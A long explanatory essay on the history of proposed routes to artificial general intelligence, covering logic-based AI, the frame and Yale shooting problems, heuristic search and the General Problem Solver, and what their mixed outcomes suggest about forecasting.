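# Past Routes to Artificial General Intelligence and What Their Failure Teaches About Forecasting

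## What counts as a route to general intelligence, and what counts as its failure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Older texts call this human-level AI, a thinking machine, or simply AI. Researchers have pursued it since before the field took its name at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In most periods since then, some of them have believed that the machines of the day lacked only one thing needed to reach it.

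The piece thought to be missing has changed over time. Some of the first AI scientists thought it was the skill behind excellent chess. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. Researchers still disagree. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) says many researchers believe that only data and model capacity are still lacking, but argues that the real shortage is of theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several "missing ingredients", including continual learning.

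Seven attempts have a record long enough to examine: programs that reason in formal logic; programs that search with rules of thumb; AM and EURISKO, two programs that discovered their own rules of thumb; expert systems, which stored specialists' know-how; Cyc, a handwritten store of common-sense knowledge; the theory that intelligence is a form of data compression; and large neural networks. Neural networks now lead the field, though researchers gave up on them more than once.

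### What "general" means

The definition above is one of several in use. Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated since), distinguishes four meanings of "general". A system might be able to solve all problems, a standard that critics like to attack but that, according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed. It might solve all problems that humans can solve, which is the definition used here. It might solve all computable problems, an exact standard that no real machine can meet. Or it might be able to try any problem that someone can represent to it, which is vaguer and closer to Wang's own work. The human standard is anthropocentric, a complaint Wang reports, but the researchers of the 1950s were mostly aiming at human abilities, so it seems fair to judge their methods by it.

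*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a harder objection, that human intelligence is not general in the first place. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. This is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to using people as the standard, since a machine can still be judged by whether it covers the range of tasks that people cover. The example also matters for the history of computer chess, because if people are bad at the game, a machine may not need much ability to beat them all.

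### Route, key problem and sufficiency claim

A route is a method that its proponents expected to lead to AGI. A key problem is the one obstacle they believed stood between the machines of their time and AGI, whatever method solves it. A sufficiency claim is the claim that solving the key problem will lead to AGI.

Chess illustrates the difference between a key problem, a route and a sufficiency claim. The key problem was playing at master level, the route was search (the systematic examination of moves and replies), and the sufficiency claim was that a program able to play master chess would have the core of human thought. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck described this belief in a 1983 book, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. They wrote that the young scientists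 of the 1950s and 1960s had faith that whoever reached the essence of great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". This is a recollection from decades later, and Muehlhauser suggests only that the belief may have fed the optimism of some researchers.

The case for chess as a route to general intelligence was roughly that a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, that strong chess depends on those principles, and that a program that plays strong chess must therefore contain them, so researchers can extract them and apply them elsewhere. The second step, that strong chess depends on those principles, is the weak one. François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a person with general abilities can use them to master chess, but that mastering chess does not imply general abilities, because it can also be done through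 shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thinking. IBM's Deep Blue used such a shortcut to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, simulating millions of possible plays every second (Science History Institute, *Thinking Machines*). *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1991 conference panel by Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, had already noted psychological studies in which human players reasoned quite differently from the programs.

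A person can be wrong about when a key problem will be solved but right about what will follow, or the reverse. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and was thirty years too early. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist on the 1991 panel, believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match for a long time, but Deep Blue did it six years later, largely with those methods. Schaeffer also expected the same methods to yield little more of interest to AI, and he was much closer to being right about that.

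Not everyone who worked on chess made the sufficiency claim. The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which laid out the basic design of a chess program, called the game a "wedge" for attacking harder problems. Deep Blue does not refute this much milder claim, though how well it held up is disputed. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says researchers used to expect techniques from chess to be useful for real-world problems, and responds "well, no". This seems too harsh, since David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, listed several ideas that had spread from chess to other parts of AI, including methods of search and of enumerating databases.

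It helps to separate the problem from the method because one problem can attract several methods. Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, was building a chess program called Morph that stored patterns from its own games and looked only one move ahead. Morph and Deep Blue took different routes to the same key problem. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Allen Newell (1983) made a similar distinction for the whole field. Its history can be written as a series of tasks that programs learned to perform, such as game-playing or medical diagnosis, or as a series of functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing knowledge or recognising things. Newell treated the two as almost independent. Key problems come from both the tasks, such as chess, and the functions, such as representing the common-sense knowledge that a machine would need for nearly every task.

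### The main techniques in outline

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols according to rules that people write. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the example of a program that is told that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, and derives that Fluffy is a mammal. The program would work just as well with g0537 in place of "cat" and g0083 in place of "mammal", because it checks only whether symbols in different statements match. The meaning is in the head of the human reader. Brooks considers this the critical problem of the approach, since something has to connect the symbols to the world. Newell and Simon, by contrast, proposed in their 1975 ACM Turing Award lecture that a machine for storing and transforming symbols has everything that general intelligence requires, given enough size and the right organisation. This is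 a looser claim of sufficiency, because it doesn't specify the right organisation.

Search treats a problem as a tree of choices. In chess, the current position is the root, and every legal move leads to a new position with its own legal replies. The program looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that gives points for advantages such as an extra rook or freedom of movement. It then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their own best move. The number of possibilities grows exponentially as the problem gets longer, which is known as the combinatorial explosion. With about 30 legal moves in a position, four half-moves give 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, lines of play, and a game of 80 half-moves gives about 10<sup>118</sup>. No computer can examine them all, so programs rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that guide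 a search without guaranteeing a solution, such as the scoring formula or a rule for skipping unpromising branches.

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a formal language, and an inference engine is the program that draws conclusions from it. According to the project's own description, reproduced by Wang, Cyc's knowledge base consists of terms, which are its vocabulary, and assertions, which are facts and rules that relate the terms. The engine finds a rule whose conditions match the stored facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the store, and repeats this until it has an answer or no rule applies. Because the two parts are separate, engineers can in principle keep the engine and replace the knowledge, moving from blood infections to mineral deposits. But writing the knowledge takes a lot of work. For example, Brooks's rule that every animal can walk needs an exception for dead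 animals, and then another rule for animals not yet born.

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. It is built from artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s to a number between 0 and 1, often with the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Engineers connect many of these neurons in layers. To train a network to recognise cats, they show it many labelled pictures, and after each mistake a procedure adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. The weights hold what the network has learned, but in a form that is hard to read.

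### Shannon's three approaches

In 1963 Shannon sorted the research of the time into three approaches, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. The logical approach is to find a decision procedure, a method guaranteed to solve every problem of a given class. Shannon's example was a program by the logician Hao Wang that proved theorems in symbolic logic. The heuristic approach uses rules of thumb instead. The neurological approach simulates the brain at the level of nerve cells. The first two are symbolic AI in the sense above. Shannon's scheme has no category for hand-written knowledge or compression.

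Shannon made no forecast about the logical approach but named two limits. Many problems have no suitable decision procedure, and where one exists, the programmer must first understand the problem in full detail. He thought heuristic programming was in its infancy and would see "remarkable advances" over the next ten or twenty years. He considered the neurological approach important and thought it had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless neurophysiology had a real breakthrough. Simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while the brain was then estimated to have about ten billion (the modern figure is 86 billion). Even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

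Shannon's timing for neural networks was good. The paper that re-established them, on training several layers at once, appeared in 1986. He was less right about where help would come from. In a chapter for the OECD, Forbus attributes the eventual success of large networks to decades of work on algorithms, graphics processors made for video games, and massive amounts of training data. He does not list neurophysiology, and Brooks remarks that artificial neurons still reflect an understanding of the brain from about 1948. Nobody ever worked out how to wire ten billion elements by hand, and training made that knowledge unnecessary.

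Shannon did not claim that any of the three would be sufficient for general intelligence. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming, but wrote in the same article that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He also distrusted predictions in general, because people extrapolate from the technology they have, and so predict faster trains but not the aeroplane.

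### Four meanings of failure

None of the routes has a simple record of failure, partly because the word covers at least four different outcomes.

The claim that solving a key problem is sufficient for general intelligence is refuted only when researchers solve the problem and generality does not follow. This happened with chess, and again with later game programs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, comes closer to a general method than Deep Blue did. Yet *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as three almost identical systems with three specialities, because a network trained on Go cannot play chess.

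Sometimes researchers never solved a route's key problem. By 1963, early work on machine translation had produced only rough, error-filled output, and Shannon suspected that really good translation would need some primitive notion of meaning as well as grammar. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled funding for the research. Such a result counts against the method, but it leaves untested any claim that solving the problem would be sufficient for general intelligence, because nobody yet knows what a solution would bring.

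Sometimes a different route solved the problem. Translation is again an example, which Forbus lists among the tasks on which large neural networks did far better than earlier approaches. In such cases, the founders of the older route chose a solvable problem but used the wrong method. If they also claimed that solving it would be sufficient for general intelligence, that claim can now be tested on the system that solved it.

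Sometimes the method survives as a component of something else. AlphaZero still searches a tree of moves, guided by a neural network. Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, mostly disappeared as a discipline, but the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of AI* traces the basis of control theory and neuroscience to it. This kind of survival shows that a method was useful, but it isn't evidence that the method was on the way to AGI.

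These four outcomes are the standard for judging each of the seven cases. More than one can apply to the same case, and a verdict on any of them holds only as of its date. Brooks counts three deaths of neural networks. The first came by 1956, when Marvin Minsky, who had written his doctoral thesis on them, had moved to the symbolic approach. The second came after a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of single-layer networks, which stopped most of the work for years. The third came about a decade after the revival of 1986, when most researchers left again. At any of those dates, an observer could have concluded that neural networks had never solved their key problem, and the evidence then available would have supported that conclusion.

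## Mechanised logic: McCarthy's Advice Taker and its successors

John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop and named the field, argued throughout his career that formal logic was the path to human-level AI, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) recounts. He thought the key problem was common sense, the practical reasoning people use in ordinary tasks. He proposed writing down what people know as sentences of logic and having a program deduce from them what to do.

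### The Advice Taker

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, first presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. The long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but McCarthy thought no existing or proposed program could discover a principle as abstract as the "opposition" in checkers. He argued that a machine must be able to represent an abstraction simply before it can discover it, and the only way he knew to express abstractions was in language. A program therefore had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it, so McCarthy planned to start with a program that could be told things.

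An ordinary program is a list of commands, and anyone who wants to change it has to know how the rest of it works. The Advice Taker would instead accept statements of fact, whose meaning depends much less on their order or on the state of the machine. By McCarthy's definition, it would have common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew. Its heuristics would also be sentences, so a user could add new ones, whereas the Logic Theorist, an earlier theorem-proving program, had its heuristics written into its code.

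McCarthy's example is a person who sits at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has the facts at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county), where "I" is the traveller. A further rule makes "at" transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. Two rules give the conditions for walking and driving between places, and another puts the traveller at the destination after a trip. The goal is want(at(I, airport)). The deduction then runs roughly as follows:

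1. The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so a traveller at the desk can walk to the car.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so a traveller at the car can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car puts the traveller at the car, and driving to the airport puts the traveller at the airport.
4. Walking and then driving therefore leads from the desk to the airport.
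5. The traveller wants to be at the airport, so do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The last formula is a command, and the program obeys it.

This leaves open how the program picks these sixteen premises out of everything in its memory. McCarthy's tentative answer was a filing system. The program would look first under the exact goal of being at the airport, then under the more general goal of being somewhere, where it would find the rules for walking and driving. Finally, it would look under wanting anything, where it would find the rules for chaining actions together. McCarthy left the details for another paper and had not started programming.

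The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience and said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His main objection, in *Discussion of the Paper*, concerned this choice of premises. Even people sometimes fail to find the facts relevant to a problem, and Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe by their relevance to whatever problem it was given. He also denied that the conclusion followed. A taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the example leaves out time, though the right choice depends on when the plane leaves and how fast the car is. Bar-Hillel thought McCarthy would have to make the argument many orders of magnitude more complex to make it sound.

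McCarthy replied that the example was meant for thinking about kinds of reasoning and was not a practical problem. He agreed that a practical model would have to be more complex, but maintained that the simple version already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make the complexity easy to add. This is the closest he came to claiming that his approach would be enough. In the paper itself, he listed five features that a system of human-level intelligence should have "at least", which makes them necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient. In his reply he made a stronger prediction, which the next three decades of work on logic tested.

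### Resolution, and searches that may never end

First-order logic, the usual language for this work, builds statements from predicates such as at(x, y), joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and generalises with "for every x" and "there is an x". Programs could soon prove theorems in it. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Zhang, 2022) credits Hao Wang with a 1959 program that proved some 350 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. Other early methods replaced the variables in a problem with particular terms, batch after batch, and tested each batch for a contradiction, but the batches soon became too large to test.

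The logician J. A. Robinson found a better method in 1965. According to *The Birth of Prolog* (Bembenek, 2016), older programs ran into avoidable combinatorial trouble because they used simple inference steps that logicians had designed for other purposes. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* argues that people need small steps because each has to be obvious at a glance, but computers do not. He replaced them all with a single larger step, resolution.

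To use it, a program writes every premise as a clause, a set of alternatives joined by "or". It then looks for two clauses of which one contains a statement and the other its negation. It fills in the variables only as far as needed to make the two match, cancels the pair, and joins whatever is left into a new clause. To prove a statement, it adds the statement's denial to the premises and resolves until a clause with nothing left in it appears, which means that the denial contradicts the premises. McCarthy's facts are enough for a short proof that the car is in the county:

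1. at(car, home). Premise.
2. at(home, county). Premise.
3. Not at(x, y), or not at(y, z), or at(x, z). Premise: "at" is transitive.
4. Not at(car, county). The denial of what is to be proved.
5. Not at(car, y), or not at(y, county). From 3 and 4, with x = car and z = county.
6. Not at(home, county). From 5 and 1, with y = home.
7. Nothing is left. From 6 and 2.

Line 5 leaves y open until line 1 supplies a value. The earlier methods would have tried the desk, the airport and everything else in turn, which can take far more work. One of Robinson's examples has just two clauses, and resolution finds the contradiction in one step, but a method that fills in terms level by level would first have to build a set of more than 10<sup>60</sup> terms.

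Resolution is complete, which means that if the premises and the denial contradict each other, it will eventually find the contradiction. If they don't, it may never stop. Robinson gave an example with two clauses that amount to "0 is a natural number" and "if x is a natural number, so is the number after x". A program given these clauses derives that 1 is a natural number, then 2, then 3, and so on for ever. Robinson described a test that catches this simple case, but no set of tests can catch every case, because Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it is provable. Provability is only semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every theorem, given time, but cannot reject every non-theorem.

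This is awkward for a program that has to act. If it has searched for an hour without finding a proof that a plan will work, there may be no proof, or the program may need another minute to find one. Its designer has to impose a time limit, and a search that reaches the limit doesn't show whether a proof exists.

### The frame problem

Bar-Hillel had complained that the airport example ignored time. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) partly answered him and offered a way to reason about change. McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts, and a "heuristic" part, which finds the solution. They worked only on the first, and called machines that manipulate facts "the best bet" for building artificial intelligence.

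McCarthy and Hayes also considered and rejected the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue. They argued that a person who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts things like "team A is getting tired", not every movement of light and shadow, and that a machine would first have to turn raw experience into descriptions of that kind. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, have since got much further with prediction than this argument suggests. One reason may be that text already describes the world in such terms, so the people who wrote it had already done this step.

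McCarthy and Hayes's own formalism is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p performs action a in situation s. Under one of their rules, if p is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key.

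McCarthy and Hayes met the frame problem, the need to state what each action leaves unchanged, in an example where a person looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. They could not prove that the call would go through, because their premises did not imply that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add a statement that looking up a number does not remove telephones, and another that it does not move the person at the other end away from home. They noted that a program with n actions and m fluents (conditions that can change) might need mn such statements.

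Suppose a household robot can take 50 actions and must keep track of 200 facts that can change. If each action changes three facts, 50 × 3 = 150 statements describe everything its actions change. Another 50 × 197 = 9,850 are needed to say what each action leaves the same, which even a child takes for granted. Each new fact that no action affects adds 50 more.

The rules for what does change raise a related difficulty. Dialling a number leads to a conversation unless someone has torn the page out of the book, the caller is blind, or the phone system is out of order. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such exceptions and observed that one can always think of more. Researchers later named this the qualification problem. Neither difficulty was visible in the airport example, which has few facts and no passing of time. Both therefore count against McCarthy's prediction that complexity would be easy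 to add once the simple case was solved.

### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

The obvious repair is to let a program assume that things stay as they are unless it has reason to think otherwise. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who meets an adviser on Thursdays and expects a meeting next Thursday, but drops the expectation on hearing that the adviser will be out of town.

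Logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn in this way are non-monotonic. McCarthy and Hayes sketched an operator meaning "normally" in 1969, but warned that it might prove useless. Three worked-out systems appeared in 1980, one by Raymond Reiter, one by McCarthy, and one by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. In Reiter's system, a default rule has the form "if A is believed, and B is consistent with everything else believed, then believe C". McCarthy's system, circumscription, assumes that chosen kinds of exception are as rare as the other premises allow. For the frame problem, McCarthy proposed a single rule that a true fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription then keeps abnormality to a minimum. In the robot example, this rule would replace all 9,850 statements of what stays the same.

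Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested the repair on a very small story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person with it. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting with a loaded gun kills, and that facts persist unless abnormal. The person should end up dead, but two accounts of the story satisfy the axioms:

| | Intended account | Unintended account |
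|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| What fails to persist | life, during the shooting | the loaded state, during the wait |

In the unintended account, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason. But each account requires exactly one abnormality, so circumscription treats them as equally good. A program can conclude only what holds in both, so it cannot conclude that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in all three kinds of non-monotonic logic. People avoid the mistake by working forwards in time and assuming at each point that nothing odd has happened yet, but the logics could not express that preference.

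Solutions came quickly. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a file from McCarthy's computer dated October 1986, reports that his group had already produced two, and *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) includes one by Vladimir Lifschitz in an appendix. Lifschitz assumed that a fact changes only if some event causes it to change, and that the list of causes should be as short as possible. Waiting causes nothing, so the gun stays loaded. The larger worry was that a story with three events could defeat logics that researchers had studied for years, which suggested that a realistic store of knowledge would hold many such surprises. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasoning with numerical probabilities had become practical and was clearly preferable in many applications.

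### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott had helped invent non-monotonic logic, so his *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) was an insider's criticism of the programme. Logicists, as he called its supporters, wanted to write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. This makes sense only if the written facts largely determine what a program should conclude from them, which requires most thinking to be deduction. McDermott argued that it isn't. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty is guessing at a cause that the facts don't prove. People also rarely prove that a plan will work before they carry it out. McDermott considered the possible defences of the logicist position, found them all inadequate, and regretfully concluded that researchers would have to start by writing programs.

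Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared disillusioned logicists to defrocked priests, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the type fully. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had understated the problems with logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the critique and added that almost all the valid deductions a program could make from its beliefs are pointless. Which ones are worth making depends on the program's goals as well as its beliefs, so two agents with the same beliefs could be "either intelligent or stupid". Bar-Hillel had raised a similar objection in 1958. Doyle still thought researchers should specify what they want a program to do before they write it, but he did not think logic alone could supply the specification.

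The logicists' best answer is *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a short reply from McCarthy's files. McDermott had written that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". The reply argues that researchers should instead ask which inferences a machine can usefully carry out by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry may see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but once mathematicians had worked out deductive geometry, a machine could prove it. Common-sense physics might also become deductive after years of slow work. The geometry example is sound, but the reply is hard to test as a forecast because it gives no date and treats slow progress as normal.

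The longer *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* took the defences one at a time. It accepted that logical models idealise real thinking, but said that someone still had to explain how people set up and maintain the idealisation. McDermott had also considered the defence that logic could describe reasoning from one level up, as a theory about which inferences to make. *Notes* rejected this too, because the theory underneath also has to work. It said that non-monotonic reasoning was less than ten years old and deserved more time.

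The notes also called logic "the only game in town", and said that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise. They included a bet that anyone who looked for another general way to express common-sense knowledge in a form that could be communicated would end up reintroducing most of logic. Large neural networks have since met the challenge. They handle everyday questions such as how to get to the airport, and no one had to write down the premises. But they did so by giving up the requirement, which the logicists took for granted, that the knowledge be in a form that can be communicated. Their weights are hard to read, so they do not settle the bet.

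### The Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government made the largest investment in logic as a basis for computing. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would store knowledge, reason with it and communicate in ordinary language. The computers would use new parallel hardware, whose speed the designers measured in logical inferences per second.

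The project took its approach to software from Prolog, a programming language of the early 1970s based on resolution. A Prolog program is a list of facts and if-then rules. The user asks a question, and the system tries to answer it by finding a proof. To keep the search fast, Prolog restricts the form of the rules and tries them in a fixed order. As a result, it can run for ever on easy questions. For example, if a programmer enters McCarthy's facts and the rule that "at" is transitive, and asks whether the car is at the airport, Prolog never answers. The Japanese researchers developed related languages that could work on many parts of a proof at once.

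By 1992 the project's researchers had built working machines with hundreds of processors, but not the planned computers that could converse and translate. Meanwhile, cheap general-purpose machines had improved quickly, and industry had little use for specialised hardware. Zhang says the project failed in 1988, although it ran for another four years.

The project is a useful test because its engineers did much of what they set out to do. By the end, inference was faster, but general intelligence had not followed. One reason is the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step of a proof, a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. Speed also does not supply missing knowledge or show which facts are relevant, the problems that Bar-Hillel and McDermott had pointed out.

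### Proof checkers

Logic did find lasting uses on a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions planning robots' actions, reasoning about how physical devices behave, and systems in which several programs reason about what the others know. Logic's most prominent use today is checking proofs, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 as a simplification. Alongside their full reasoning program, they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that would check each step of a proof as a person gave it, without looking for proofs itself.

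Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, works in this way for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, which is richer than first-order logic. A small central program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof doesn't require choosing which steps to try, because the proof already contains them. Finding the proof is the difficult part, and neural networks now do much of that work. In 2026 they found proofs for problems that had been open for decades, and Lean verified several of them. A model can try any number of bad ideas, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks.

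The division of labour suits mathematics because mathematicians can state their premises exactly. Even so, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended, since Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Confirming this is much harder outside mathematics. A checker could have certified McCarthy's deduction that the traveller should walk to the car, but that would not have answered Bar-Hillel's question about taking a taxi, which concerned what the premises left out.

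## Heuristic search: the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

A program that looks for a proof has to choose each step, whereas Lean can check a proof without choosing any. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw took this choice as their key problem. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They used heuristic search, and they thought people solved problems in much the same way, so a program that searched well would also be a theory of the human mind.

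### The arithmetic of combinatorial explosion

A search problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of operators, the moves that turn one state into another. If b operators apply in every state and the solution is d steps away, there are b<sup>d</sup> sequences of that length to examine. Researchers call b the branching factor and d the depth. The table shows how long a computer that examines a million sequences per second would need to examine them all.

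| | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 options per step | 10<sup>12</sup> sequences, 11.6 days | 10<sup>24</sup> sequences, 32 billion years |
| 3 options per step | 531,441 sequences, half a second | 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> sequences, 3.3 days |

The lower row shows what a heuristic can achieve if it reliably discards seven out of ten options. It cuts a search that would take days to half a second, and at 24 steps it turns an impossible search into a slow one. But the number of possibilities still grows exponentially, so the heuristic only increases the number of steps at which the search becomes hopeless. It may also discard the one option that leads to the solution.

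### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The program worked backwards from the target theorem. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by filling in variables. If it found none, it looked for an easier problem to solve instead. To prove B, it could find a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and try to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it could find "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C". A similarity test discarded known theorems that looked too different from the target to be useful.

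The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. Its creators listed the program as a coauthor of a short article on the results, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently rejected for that reason.

Hao Wang was less impressed, because this part of logic has a decision procedure and a program doesn't need heuristics to prove its theorems. Wang's own program of 1959 did much better without them, and he compared the Logic Theorist to a butcher's knife that had failed to kill a chicken. The criticism is fair to the results, but Newell and Simon wanted methods that would also work on problems with no decision procedure. They also had to invent programming tools. The National Academies Press' *Allen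 Newell* credits their Information Processing Languages with introducing two techniques that programmers still use, list processing and recursive programming, in which a routine can call itself.

### Means-ends analysis, step by step

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the three began in 1957, was their attempt to separate the problem-solving method from the subject matter. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version in detail. The program's core deals only with objects, operators and the differences between objects, and contains nothing specific to logic or any other subject. Its goals are of three types, which are to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference, and to apply an operator. Each can create goals of the other types. GPS works by means-ends analysis. It finds the most important difference between the present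 state and the goal, then chooses an operator that reduces it. If the operator doesn't apply yet, GPS sets a new goal of reaching a state where it does.

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the puzzles GPS solved. In a small version, three disks of different sizes are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and never onto a smaller one. Before the program can start, people have to write the following:

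| What people supply | For the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|
| States | Which peg each disk is on |
| Operators | Move a disk to another peg, provided no smaller disk is on either peg |
| Differences | A disk is on the wrong peg |
| Table of connections | If a disk is on the wrong peg, try moving that disk |
| Ranking of differences | Deal with larger disks first |

Means-ends analysis then runs like this:

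1. The highest-ranked difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C. The table of connections gives the operator: move the large disk to C.
2. The operator doesn't apply, because two smaller disks are on A. The medium disk ranks higher, and B is the only peg where it would be out of the way, so moving it to B becomes a subgoal.
3. The small disk blocks that move as well. The program moves the small disk to C and the medium disk to B.
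4. The small disk now blocks peg C. The program moves it to B, on top of the medium disk, and moves the large disk to C.
5. The next difference is the medium disk, which is on B instead of C. The program moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and finally the small disk to C.

The program solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, and never tries a wrong move. Much of this success comes from the ranking, which a person wrote. If the ranking put smaller disks first, the program would place the small disk on C at once and then have to keep moving it out of the way. The puzzle also has only 27 states, so even a blind search would solve it quickly.

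### How general the General Problem Solver was

Newell called the part that people wrote for each subject a "task environment". In GPS-2-2, the core took about 4,700 words of computer memory, the task environment for logic took 2,100, and the one for a river-crossing puzzle took 900. Only these two task environments were complete. Newell's instructions for adding another have about twenty headings, including the operators, the table of connections and the ranking of differences.

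The river-crossing puzzle shows how much could depend on these choices. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Newell had to add a special routine for the crossings because the format used for logic did not suit them. The obvious difference to reduce is the number of people still on the wrong bank, but halfway through the solution two people have to go back together, which undoes the progress of the previous crossing. The computer scientist Saul Amarel later used the same puzzle to study how the formulation of a problem affects the efficiency of a search. Some formulations made the puzzle far easier than others, but it was Amarel rather than the program who found the better ones.

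Newell was aware of the problem, and Ernst and Newell (1967) addressed it in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. A later version of GPS handled eleven kinds of task, but people still had to formulate each one. A computing text in the Atari Archives collection says users had "very little guidance" on how to do this, and that success depended heavily on specific features of the objects and operators they chose. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that GPS did not learn, and that its rigid way of breaking up goals limited the problems it could solve. They still think that any mind that plans probably needs something like its basic procedure.

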